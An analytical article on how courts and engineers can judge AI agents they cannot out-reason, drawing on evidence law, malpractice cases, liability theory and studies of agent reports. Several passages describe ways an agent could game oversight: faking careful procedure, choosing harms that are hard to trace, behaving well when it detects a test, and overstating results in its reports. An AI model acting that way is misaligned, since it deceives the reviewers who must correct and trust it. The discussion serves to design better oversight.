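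This is the worst kind of error for the agent's incentives. The seller in Scott and Triantis's example paid for a better finish because the court was more likely to condemn bad work than good. If judges are no more likely to admit a sound study than a flawed one, a party gains nothing at this stage by paying for a control group, though it may gain later if the other side's lawyers or the jury notice the flaw. In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?* (2009), McAuliff, Kovera and Gabriel Nunez gave similar versions of a study to 248 people eligible for jury service. These people rated the sound study above the one with no control group, but did not give lower ratings to studies with a confound or experimenter bias, and none of the flaws changed their verdicts.

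Jurors may also trust an expert more because a judge has allowed the testimony. N. J. Schweitzer and Michael Saks found in *The Gatekeeper Effect* (2009) that people were more persuaded by scientific evidence when it was presented in a trial, apparently because they assumed that the judge had checked it. A judge who can't tell good studies from bad ones can therefore make a bad study more convincing by admitting it.

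Even honest experts may also be less reliable than they look. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files. The researchers told some that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two standard scales of the risk of reoffending. If they were unbiased, the two groups would have given about the same scores.

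Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The gap was larger on the scale that left more to the expert's judgement, where it reached 0.85 standard deviations for one offender. At that size, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, instead of half the time. Because the researchers assigned the sides at random, the gap cannot come from lawyers picking experts who already agreed with them. In a real case, that selection would widen the gap. The result also suggests that a judge could ask experts to use scales with more fixed scoring rules, since these leave less room for bias.

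### What training and procedure can do

Legal education alone does not seem to teach people to evaluate research. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett tested American graduate students on problems about statistics and research methods. Over two years, psychology students improved a great deal, medical students somewhat, and law students hardly at all. Judges who struggle with control groups may be able to understand them but never have had a reason to learn.

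*Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (2011), by the economist Michael Baye and the legal scholar Joshua Wright, compares decisions in American antitrust cases from 1996 to 2006 by judges who had and had not attended a basic course in economics. Parties were significantly less likely to appeal against the decisions of judges who had taken the course, but the training seemed to help only in simpler cases. It made no clear difference in cases with complex economic evidence, which were more likely to be appealed.

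The measure is indirect because a party may accept a wrong decision or appeal a right one. Judges who choose to study economics may also have already been better at it. But the pattern is plausible, and it is discouraging for a judge who reviews an agent more capable than any expert. A short course can teach her to ask for a control group, but not to follow work that even her instructors find difficult.

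Training can influence a judge's opinions as well as her skill. In *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu studied a two-week economics course that about 40 per cent of federal judges had attended by 1990. After attending, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed longer criminal sentences. The course's designers affected those decisions, whether or not the decisions were better. An AI developer that taught overseers how to judge its systems could influence their decisions in the same way.

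The traditional remedy is to call another expert, but this may make jurors more sceptical without helping them tell good evidence from bad. In *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (2008), Lora Levett and Kovera varied the quality of one expert's research. Some mock jurors also read testimony from an opposing expert, who in one version explained what was wrong with the research. These jurors became more sceptical of the first expert whether or not her work was flawed, which would hurt a party with good evidence as much as a party with bad evidence.

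Valerie Hans and colleagues tested more modest aids in *Science in the Jury Box* (2011). They showed 480 people called for jury service a videotaped trial in which experts disagreed about DNA evidence. Some juries could take notes and ask questions, or had a checklist or a notebook with the experts' slides. These aids improved understanding a little at best. People who had studied more science and mathematics understood more to begin with.

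Changing the legal test appears to matter less than expected. In *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* (2005), Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon examined whether defendants in states that used *Frye* were keener to move their cases to federal court, where the supposedly stricter *Daubert* test applies. They found no sign of this. Judges may apply much the same scrutiny under either test because they have become more aware of unreliable expert evidence.

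### Machine output without an expert

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, which leaves a gap when an AI system produces the opinion. If an engineer uses the grid agent's analysis to reach her own conclusion, the judge can examine her reasons for relying on it. But the company could instead have a clerk print out the agent's estimate that the risk of a blackout was 0.4 per cent and read it to the jury. The clerk isn't an expert and offers no opinion, so it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies. Furman gives the example of a witness who presents a facial recognition match but only pressed the button.

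The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which Furman chairs, proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to seek public comment, with the Department of Justice opposed, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The published version would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if the same statement from a human would have been expert testimony. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

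The May meeting agenda of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reports two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Of the 59 comments that arrived by the deadline, Furman's committee counted three that supported the rule outright, 27 that supported it with changes and 27 that opposed it. Many people thought that "machine-generated" was too broad, since it could include emails and faxes, and that nobody would know which instruments counted as simple.

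Some critics thought the rule was unnecessary. The Department of Justice wrote that it would "serve little purpose" because existing rules already cover such evidence, as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. The American Bar Association also called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) hearing packet for January argued that parties were unlikely to risk presenting something so technical without an expert. Federal public defenders disagreed and told the committee that they were already seeing this happen in criminal cases. One of them distinguished software that copies the contents of a phone, which may need no expert, from an AI tool that does an expert's work by going through the copy and inferring who knows whom.

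The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) made the opposite objection, that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. If a rule sets out when AI output is admissible without an expert, parties might take it as encouragement to leave the expert out, and their opponents cannot cross-examine an AI system. Other commenters therefore wanted to require an expert every time.

At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee considered three new drafts. One required an expert to persuade the judge that the system was reliable, and another also required an expert at trial. The committee preferred the third, which "ordinarily" requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence but lets the judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. This draft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general, drops the exemption for simple instruments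 and requires the party to give its opponent reasonable notice.

Under a draft note, judges should ask whether the training data represent the population in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. They should also ask what records the system keeps or deletes, whether someone can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators and the opponent have had access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. The party offering it can overcome this by having an expert explain how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that the system seldom makes mistakes.

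The committee decided not to publish the new draft for comment yet and agreed unanimously to discuss it with AI specialists and litigators in the autumn. Furman's report to the Standing Committee, which supervises the process and met on 3 and 4 June (Judicial Conference, 2026), listed Rule 707 only for information and recommended no action on it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

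The committee turned the autumn discussion into a symposium, scheduled for October 2026, on whether Rule 707 was necessary at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules. No version of Rule 707 is in force.

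The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution in an article whose abstract appears in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*. Witnesses generally may not repeat what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI systems and use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. The clerk could then not simply read out the grid agent's estimate. Furman's committee had doubted that hearsay law would fit, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination. Bellin's approach may still be easier for a weak judge to apply, since she would exclude the statement unless a recognised exception applied.

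### Goldman's sources when the agent has no human equal

These tests all depend on someone understanding the subject, even if the judge does not. Suppose the grid agent balances loads better than any engineer, and nobody can fully follow how it does so. The engineers who review its decision are then novices, and so is every human expert they could call. Some of Goldman's five sources of evidence remain much more useful than others in this situation.

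The agent's arguments become harder to use. Goldman's novice watches two experts argue and takes success as a sign of knowledge. An agent that knows more than the human expert and also argues better will probably win whether its decision was good or bad, so the engineers learn little from its victory. They can learn more from the claims they are able to check. If the agent says it spared the generator because a line had cooled to 70 degrees by 2:20, they can compare this with a thermometer that the agent does not control, though they still won't know whether 70 degrees was a good enough reason.

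The engineers can get agreement only from other AI systems, unless they count the opinions of humans who know less. Ten copies of the same model that approve of the decision are much like Goldman's followers who repeat their leader. Models from different developers should be more independent, but they can still share errors. The engineers could measure how often these models make the same mistake on questions with known answers and discount their agreement by that rate, but they cannot be sure that the same discount applies to questions no human can answer.

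Credentials depend on an examiner, and nobody is qualified to examine the agent as a senior engineer examines a junior one. Testers can still set problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. They might simulate a grid with a hidden fault and check whether the agent keeps the power on. A certificate based on such tests is more useful for conditions that resemble the simulations than for those nobody thought to simulate, which is why the draft note to Rule 707 includes a question about similar circumstances.

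The agent earns no fee, but its training may have given it goals that its developer did not intend, and financial records would not reveal them. The company can, however, repeat Murrie's experiment to test whether the agent favours the side it works for. It can give the same logs to many copies, tell half that they are advising the company and half that they are advising the factory, and compare their estimates of risk. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.85 standard deviations, it would need about 22 runs on each side. For a gap of 0.05, it would need about 6,300, which is feasible with software but not with psychologists. The comparison would miss a bias that the copies have on both sides, such as a general reluctance to use the generator, and it would fail if they recognised the experiment and behaved well because of it.

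Track records remain the most useful evidence, for the reason Goldman gave in his eclipse example. The engineers do not need to understand load balancing to see whether the lights went out, and the factory's own meters will record a blackout even if the agent doesn't report it. But blackouts are rare. To be 95 per cent confident that the nightly risk is below 0.5 per cent, the engineers would need to see 598 nights in a row without one, or more than 19 months. If 20 similar grids used the same agent, 30 nights would be enough, provided that the results were independent. They would not be independent if one storm covered several grids. The engineers might also have to start counting again after an update to the agent. Some bad decisions, such as running lines hot enough to wear them out early, would not show up in the record for years.

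A long record shows whether the company should keep using the agent, but the engineers have to decide whether the agent acted reasonably on one particular night. Suppose the record convinces them that only 1 per cent of the agent's decisions are unreasonable, and that an unreasonable decision makes a blackout two and a half times as likely. After a blackout, the chance that the decision was unreasonable is only about 2.5 per cent. Engineers who relied on the record alone would therefore excuse the agent after every blackout, including the ones it caused by carelessness.

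## Judging peers' practice, procedure or results instead of the decision

Courts have long faced the engineers' problem with doctors, company directors and government scientists, whose decisions judges often cannot redo. They usually judge something easier, such as whether other professionals would have done the same, whether the agent followed a proper procedure, or how often its work causes harm. Or they may make whoever caused the harm pay for it, without asking whether they took care.

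### What other professionals do

In 1954 John Bolam, a patient at Friern Hospital in London, fractured both hip sockets during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant, and nobody had held him down. Some doctors used relaxants routinely, while others thought the drugs too risky. When Bolam sued, the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that "a responsible body of medical men" accepts, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

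Under this test a judge needs to know only which doctors are responsible and what they accept, not which treatment is better. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* shows how much of the decision the test takes away from the judge. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a comment on the case, describes how two-year-old Patrick Bolitho had two frightening breathing episodes in hospital. Nurses called the registrar, Dr Horn, but she did not come. Patrick then had a cardiac arrest that caused severe brain damage, and he later died. The health authority admitted that Dr Horn should have come or sent a deputy. But she said that even if she had come, she would not have put a tube down his airway, and only a tube would have prevented the cardiac arrest. The case therefore depended on whether leaving him without a tube would have been acceptable practice.

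Five experts said that any competent doctor would have inserted the tube, and three said that inserting it would not have been appropriate. The trial judge recognised the strength of the argument that the tube was the safe option, but he thought that acting on it would mean substituting his own views for those of medical experts. He declined to choose between the leading experts on each side because both were truthful and distinguished. Patrick's mother lost at trial and again in the House of Lords in 1997.

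The Lords did allow a judge to reject an expert opinion that "cannot be logically supported at all", though Lord Browne-Wilkinson expected this to happen very seldom. One of his two examples was *Hucks v Cole*, in which a doctor did not give penicillin to a patient whose skin infection he knew could lead to blood poisoning. Several distinguished doctors testified that they would have done the same, but the court found him negligent because he could easily have avoided a grave danger. The other case was about the practice of lawyers in Hong Kong. *The Bolam Test Lives On* points out that judges are lawyers themselves, so they are likely to feel more able to condemn what lawyers do.

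A defendant can exploit the *Bolam* test because he needs only a few respectable supporters. Suppose 5 per cent of doctors would defend a certain treatment. If the defendant's lawyers ask 100 doctors, they have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least three who would defend it, and three is the number of experts the health authority called in *Bolitho*.

American courts have sometimes held that the usual practice in a field was careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost barges of coal in a gale off New Jersey. They had no working radios, which would have brought them the weather forecast in time to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and he held the owners responsible.

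The Supreme Court of Washington applied the same idea to medicine in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had seen two ophthalmologists for years about trouble with her contact lenses. By the time one of them measured the pressure in her eyes, she was 32 and had lost most of her field of vision to glaucoma. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court held that the doctors were negligent anyway, since the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

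The court may well have been wrong. If a test cost $10, finding one case would cost $250,000. If the test also gave a false alarm for one healthy person in 20, doctors would send about 1,250 people for needless further examination for each case they found. Saving someone's sight might still justify this, but whether it does depends on figures that a judge is unlikely to know without help. The state legislature later passed a statute on the standard of care in medicine, but the same court held in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) that the *Helling* rule survived it.

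In all these cases the missing precaution was one a layperson could picture, such as a radio or a dose of penicillin. Judges overrule a profession when they think they understand the precaution, so this safeguard weakens as the gap in ability grows. *Helling* suggests that judges can also be too confident about precautions that look simple.

In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law many courts follow, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. Peters calls the restatement's test a fundamental shift because the Institute had previously let doctors' customary practices set the legal standard (*Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, 2024). The new standard is instead the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" (quoted in Healthcare Perspectives Blog, *A New Standard of Care for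 Medical Liability*, 2025). Juries can sometimes override customary practice if it falls short of contemporary standards, according to *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* in the medical journal *JAMA*.

The difference matters when professionals do not do what they think they should. Suppose 90 per cent of doctors skip a test, but most of them would say that a competent colleague performs it. A doctor who skips it is following custom, but he could lose under the new standard. The judge still depends on doctors to tell her what they think.

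Any version of the test needs peers who decide independently. If the same AI agent ran every grid in the country, its own conduct would set the custom, so it could never fall short. If only human operators counted as peers, the agent would depart from their practice whenever it found something better, and the engineers could not tell those departures from careless ones. An agent trying to avoid blame would then copy the human operators and leave much of its ability unused. The restatement's wording leaves more room for new methods, since peers can regard a method as competent before they use it themselves, but only if they understand it.

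### How the agent reached the decision

Under the business judgment rule, American courts presume that company directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. Unless a plaintiff rebuts that presumption, the courts do not ask whether the decision was wise. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Trans Union's directors had approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without a written valuation. The Supreme Court of Delaware held them liable for failing to inform themselves, without having to decide what the company was worth.

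A judge who reviews procedure has to know which steps a careful agent would take, which is easier than knowing what the agent should have concluded. But she learns little if the agent takes those steps only to satisfy her. After *Van Gorkom*, a board that had already made up its mind could protect itself by holding a longer meeting and paying a bank for a valuation.

Two judges of the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, argued about how far this approach should go in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The Environmental Protection Agency had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages, saying that lead from exhausts endangered public health. A three-judge panel went through the studies and struck down the order, but the full court reinstated it by five votes to four.

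Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but thought that judges should stay out of the science. He wrote that review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" is "dangerously unreliable", because it invites plausible but simplistic judgments about technical data. He wanted courts to make sure that the agency explained its decision, disclosed its evidence and gave other people time to respond, so that scientists and the public could find the mistakes. He also complained that the agency's record was so disorganised that the court had to work out for itself which steps the agency had taken and when.

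Judge Harold Leventhal replied that Congress had given courts the job of checking that agencies act rationally, and that courts cannot do this "in a vacuum of understanding". He thought judges could learn enough background to follow an agency's reasoning without deciding the technical questions themselves. In his view, no review would be better than a charade in which judges approve decisions they have not examined.

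The dissent in the same case gives some support to both. A study had found that New Yorkers breathed more lead than Philadelphians but had less of it in their blood. The agency played the study down because people's diets also contain lead and might differ between the cities, and it relied instead on comparisons within metropolitan areas. Judge Malcolm Wilkey asked how diet could matter when comparing New York with Philadelphia but not when comparing Harlem with Scarsdale, a wealthy suburb. It takes no toxicology to see the force of that question, but a judge who looked only at procedure would never have asked it.

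Wilkey concluded that the agency had made no plausible case that lead in the air contributed significantly to lead in people's blood. Between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third. He was judging the evidence available at the time, and his criticism of the agency's reasoning may have been fair. But, much as Bazelon had feared, he could find a flaw in the agency's argument without knowing whether its conclusion was false.

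Bazelon's approach has a similar weakness. Suppose a critic raises an objection about diet, and the agency publishes a ten-page answer. A judge who reviews only the procedure can see that the agency answered, but she can't tell whether it dealt with the objection. In 1978 the US Supreme Court, in *Vermont Yankee*, told lower courts to stop requiring agencies to follow procedures that were not in the law. Judges could no longer invent the safeguards Bazelon wanted, but they continued to review the substance of agencies' decisions.

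An AI agent can make its procedure look careful with almost no effort. If the power company requires the agent to compare three plans, the agent can compare its favourite with two obviously bad ones. If the company requires an engineer's approval, the engineer may simply approve whatever the agent proposes. An article in the Harvard JOLT Digest argues that rules requiring a human to approve an AI system's decisions wrongly assume that the human can intervene. It cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot led people through a simulated fire emergency. Even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier, everyone followed it instead of taking a clearly marked exit.

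Without peers, the engineers also have no established procedure to compare with the agent's. Human operators sleep on a decision or consult a colleague, and neither habit suits an agent that has a few seconds to act. Bazelon's remedy has the same difficulty, since it relies on a scientific community that can find the errors. The engineers could, however, choose which steps to require by looking at their effects. If simulating a line failure before each decision reduced outages on the grids that tried it, the engineers could require the simulation without knowing exactly why it helped. They would need reliable figures on outages to do this.

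### How often things go wrong

A judge could also use those figures directly. In *Reasonable AI* (2025), the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes that courts call an AI system negligent if it causes injury more often than the people and AI systems that do the same kind of work. He thinks that comparing it only with people would set too low a standard, since AI can and should outperform them at many tasks. He also thinks there are often too few AI systems to compare it only with other AI.

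Suppose human drivers have four accidents per million miles and the leading AI driver has two. While humans drive 90 per cent of all miles, the combined rate is 3.8, so a second AI system with three accidents per million miles is not negligent. Once the leading AI drives 90 per cent of the miles, the combined rate is 2.2, and the second system would be negligent. Diamantis intends the standard to become stricter in this way as AI improves. He also argues that companies would have a reason to release every system that makes people safer overall, and no others.

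The judge needs to know almost nothing about how the system works, but she does need accurate counts of injuries and miles, and a definition of "the same kind of work". The company can exploit that definition. Suppose humans have one accident per million miles on motorways and five in cities, and split their miles equally between the two, so their overall rate is three. An AI system has 1.2 on motorways and six in cities, but does 90 per cent of its driving on motorways, so its overall rate is about 1.7. It appears almost twice as safe as people, although it is more dangerous than they are on both kinds of road.

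The choice of comparison matters for a single accident too. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* discusses a Santa Monica crash in which a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a school. If the judge compares the car's reaction time with a human's, the car may do well. The safety engineer Philip Koopman instead compares the car with a careful driver, who would have slowed down among double-parked cars and children before anyone ran into the road.

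Diamantis's test can also leave victims without a successful claim against the company. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, he confirmed that a company would escape liability if its car malfunctioned and killed someone but had fewer accidents than the baseline. A company whose system is comfortably below the baseline therefore gains nothing in court from repairing a known fault, even if the repair is cheap. And because the test counts how often a system causes injury, a small accident appears to count as much as a disaster.

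Including the system's own record in the baseline doesn't change whether it does worse than the baseline, as long as there are other systems to compare it with. If there are none, its own rate is the baseline, and it can never count as negligent. Like custom, the test stops working once the agent has no peers, unless the judge picks a fixed rate in advance. She then has to decide how much harm is acceptable and establish that the agent causes less.

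Showing that an agent's failure rate is low takes many trials. If an agent fails with probability *p*, the chance that it has no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3, so after *n* trials with no failures, the judge can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take 82 years on a single grid at one trial a night. If there is one failure, she needs about 47,000 trials.

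Collecting enough results can be manageable for common activities. Deaths and injuries are rare compared with the distance people drive, so testers need an enormous number of miles to show that a self-driving car is safe, according to an abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers*. American drivers cause roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the formula a self-driving car would have to go about 270 million miles without a death to show that it does better. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 200 miles a day, would cover that distance in about 15 months.

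A track record is less useful for judging unusual decisions. Suppose the agent disconnects an entire city one night to stop a failure from spreading to the rest of the country. It has never done this before, so *n* is zero. The engineers could count its ordinary decisions instead, but 30,000 nights of moving power between lines don't test whether it knows when to cut off a city. Counting all emergencies would give them more cases, but less similar ones. Simulated nights would count only as far as they resembled a real one. And if a failure would be disastrous, the engineers can't wait for enough failures to measure the rate.

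### How a known outcome changes the verdict

Where there is nothing to count, the judge has to assess the single decision, usually knowing how it turned out. That knowledge influences experts as well as laypeople. In 1991 Caplan, Posner and Cheney, in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to rate the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was made temporary.

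Baron and Hershey (1988) found that people rated the thinking behind medical and gambling decisions as better when the decisions turned out well, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. Those doctors might have taken a worse outcome as evidence of worse care, but these participants had no such reason to consider the outcome. When asked, they said that they should not take outcomes into account.

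In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) ran an experiment resembling a negligence trial. Seventy-six Stanford students listened to evidence about whether the city of Duluth should pay someone to operate a drawbridge in winter, to stop ice and debris from collecting under it and causing a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cause $1 million of damage, so Hand's test required an operator if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 per cent. Some students decided in advance, as members of a planning committee. The rest acted as jurors and were told that the city had hired nobody and a flood had damaged a bakery.

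Only 24 per cent of the committee members would have hired the operator, but 57 per cent of the jurors found the city negligent for not doing so. The judge warned half of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways things could have turned out. This made no detectable difference, as 56 per cent of those jurors found against the city, compared with 58 per cent of the others. The jurors were students who decided alone and received no instructions about the burden of proof, so real juries might behave somewhat differently.

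Part of the shift could be sensible, since a flood, like the blackout on the grid, is some evidence that the risk was high. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts have not treated such evidence consistently. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 24 per cent chance that the river floods in 15 per cent of years, and a 76 per cent chance that it floods in 5 per cent. A flood in the first winter should raise her estimate of the yearly risk from 7.4 per cent to about 9.9 per cent, which is still too low to justify the operator. The city did not have that evidence when it decided, and Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors were told to use only what the city could have known.

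Kamin and Rachlinski point out that agents who expect to be judged this way will spend more on precautions than the risk justifies. Custom and procedure give a judge some protection against hindsight, because both existed before anybody knew the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski also discuss having jurors judge the conduct before they learn what happened, but jurors in a negligence trial will guess that there was an accident.

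The power company could do this better than a court can. It could give outside reviewers the logs from 20 nights, cut off at the moment of decision, without telling them which night ended in a blackout. If they rated that night's decision no worse than the others, the engineers would have a good reason not to blame the agent for the blackout. The outcome couldn't mislead the reviewers, but they would still need enough skill to tell a good decision from a bad one.

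### Paying for harm regardless of care

Justice Robert Utter, concurring in *Helling v. Carey*, agreed that the two ophthalmologists should pay, but disliked putting moral blame on doctors who had taken all their profession's usual precautions. He thought the court was in effect imposing something close to strict liability.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), by the economist Steven Shavell, compares the two approaches. To apply a negligence rule, a court has to know how careful the agent was and how careful it should have been. Under strict liability, it needs to know only what harm occurred and who caused it. The grid engineers therefore do not have to estimate the chance of a blackout. If the company must pay for any blackout that the generator would have prevented, and the agent tries to keep the company's costs down, the agent makes the estimate itself. At a 1 per cent risk,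 it expects a bill of $2,000 and runs the generator for $1,000. At 0.4 per cent, it expects a bill of $800 and leaves the generator off. Both choices are right, and the agent uses its greater knowledge to make them rather than to fool a judge.

Shavell showed that strict liability also affects how much an agent does. Suppose a robotaxi trip earns its operator $5 and causes an average of $7 of harm even when the car drives perfectly. The operator makes the trip under a negligence rule, because it owes nothing when the car drives carefully, but not under strict liability, because it would owe $7 on average.

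None of this requires peers, but the judge still has to decide what caused the harm, which can be as technical as deciding whether the agent was careful. Anyone can see that the falling barrel injured the man in *Byrne v. Boadle*, but it takes a power engineer to say whether the line would have tripped at four in the morning even with the generator running. An agent can exploit this by choosing risks whose effects are slow, scattered or hard to trace. If the engineers can trace only 40 per cent of blackouts to their cause, the agent's expected bill at a 1 per cent risk falls from $2,000 to $800, and it leaves the generator off when it shouldn't.

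Strict liability also works only if the company can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a company has $50 million, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its AI system will cause $10 billion of damage. The average harm is $10 million a year, but the company expects to pay only $50,000 a year, because it can't lose more than it has. A precaution that costs $30,000 a year and halves the risk would prevent an average of $5 million of harm a year. Under strict liability, it would save the company only $25,000 a year, so the company doesn't take it.

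A competent judge applying a negligence rule would do better here. If she required the precaution, a company that took it would owe nothing after an accident, so it would spend the $30,000 to save the full $50,000. But she would have to know that the precaution was worth taking, and strict liability was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. Compulsory insurance could help in theory, since an insurer with more money would charge riskier companies more. But the insurer would need to assess the risk, and few could cover the largest disasters.

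After a bad enough catastrophe, there might be no working court to award damages. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has therefore proposed punitive damages in smaller cases, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that shows it could have done much more. A company would pay something for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened. This is hard for a weak judge, because she has to look at a minor accident and estimate the probability of a disaster that has never occurred, without any of the counts that Diamantis would give her.

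Strict liability may also discourage useful activities. Diamantis thinks it would slow innovation and put domestic companies at a disadvantage internationally. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of benefits that go to people other than the developer. Suppose a model would bring society $100 million of benefits and, despite every reasonable precaution, cause $30 million of harm. If its developer would earn only $20 million from it, strict liability would turn that profit into a $10 million loss. The developer would not release the model, and society would lose a net benefit of $70 million. Under a negligence rule, the developer would release it.

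The negligence rule leads to the opposite mistake when the developer's $20 million is the entire benefit. A careful developer still releases the model, although it does $10 million more harm than good. Which mistake is more common depends on how much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. That share may be large for a general-purpose model that millions of people use cheaply. It is probably smaller for the grid agent, because the factory pays for its electricity.

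## What record an AI agent leaves for its reviewer

A judge has to find out what an agent did before she can compare it with its peers, check its procedure or count its accidents. A human operator leaves a few notes and gradually forgets what happened, but an AI agent can leave a list of every command it gave and many pages of reasoning, often more than its reviewers can read. How far they can rely on each part of this record depends on who produced it.

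### Who produces each part

| Part of the record | Example from the grid | Who produces it | What the agent controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action log | The command that shifted power to two other lines | The software that runs the agent | What it does, but not whether the software logs it |
| Tool outputs | Temperature readings and load forecasts | The sensor or program the agent consulted | Which tools it uses and what it asks them |
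| State of outside systems | The factory's meter, the tripped line | Other people's equipment | Only what its actions change |
| Written reasoning | Notes the agent made while deciding | The agent | Every word |
| Final report | Its account of the night | The agent | Every word, once it knows the outcome |

The table describes a well-arranged record. A log that an agent keeps itself is no more independent than the agent's report. The grid agent also chose which readings to store, so some important ones may be missing.

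Tool outputs may also be less independent of the agent than they look. An agent that writes and runs a test program cannot change the result, but it chose the test.

The state of outside systems is the part of the record that the agent controls least. The factory's meter shows when the power failed, but not what the agent knew at two in the morning or how close the grid came to failing on nights when nothing went wrong.

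The agent's written reasoning is the only direct evidence of why it acted. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before each action, so the text dates from before the outcome. It sometimes includes an explicit plan to get round a test. But it may also omit something that influenced the decision, and the reviewer has no other record of the model's thinking to check it against.

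### Reports that improve when someone asks

A busy reviewer is most likely to read the final report. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that agents' write-ups of their own research overstated the results. A reader who could not repeat the experiments could have noticed this only by comparing the write-up with the rest of the record.

Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, tested whether clearer instructions lead coding agents to report better. The agents worked on ten small tasks in a purpose-built program of about 600 lines, such as fixing a check that rejected valid email addresses. They received either an ordinary request, like one a colleague might write, or an explicit contract that set out the goal, the files they could change and the evidence they had to return. Of the 64 runs, 60 formed pairs that differed only in the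 type of instruction, and the other four added a fixed template for the report. Hidden tests checked the work, and then three AI reviewers rated each run without knowing which instructions the agent had received.

All 64 runs passed the hidden tests, and no agent touched a file it should have left alone, so the contract had no room to improve the work, but it did improve the evidence. The average rating for sufficiency of evidence rose from 3.90 to 4.73 out of 5, increasing in 22 of the 30 pairs and falling in none. Under the contract, 93 per cent of reports listed the changed files with reasons and 80 per cent mentioned known limitations. Only 7 per cent of the ordinary reports listed the files with reasons, and none mentioned limitations. No agent in either group discussed the remaining risks, but all four agents with the template did, because it had a heading for them. The contract made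 the agents process 13 per cent more text and take 38 per cent longer.

This is encouraging for a weak judge, who can ask for a list of limitations without knowing what should be on it. But because every run was correct, the experiment can't show whether a fuller report helps a reviewer recognise bad work. An agent that had done the job badly might fill in the template just as neatly, and its effort would then have gone into looking careful instead of doing the job carefully. The reviewers accepted 86 per cent of the work outright without the contract and 93 per cent with it, although the work was equally good. That difference could be chance, but if it is real, the fuller report itself won some of the approval.

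The reviewers and the agents also came from the same family of models, so they may have liked the same style of report. But when an agent claimed to have fixed four failing tests and only two had been failing, two of the three reviewers noticed and lowered their ratings.

### What the evidence can settle

A reviewer can rely less on the agent's report by checking the outside systems directly. *AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026) starts with an agent that reports a successful refund. Its reviewer wants to know whether the money moved exactly once, whether the agent changed only the right order, and whether it asked someone first if the owner was unclear. The AgentEval system separates three questions: what the agent did, what the evidence establishes about it, and whether that conclusion still holds for present use. The software that runs the agent records the state of the accounts before and after, and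 the events in between. It also hides the checker and the expected answers from the agent.

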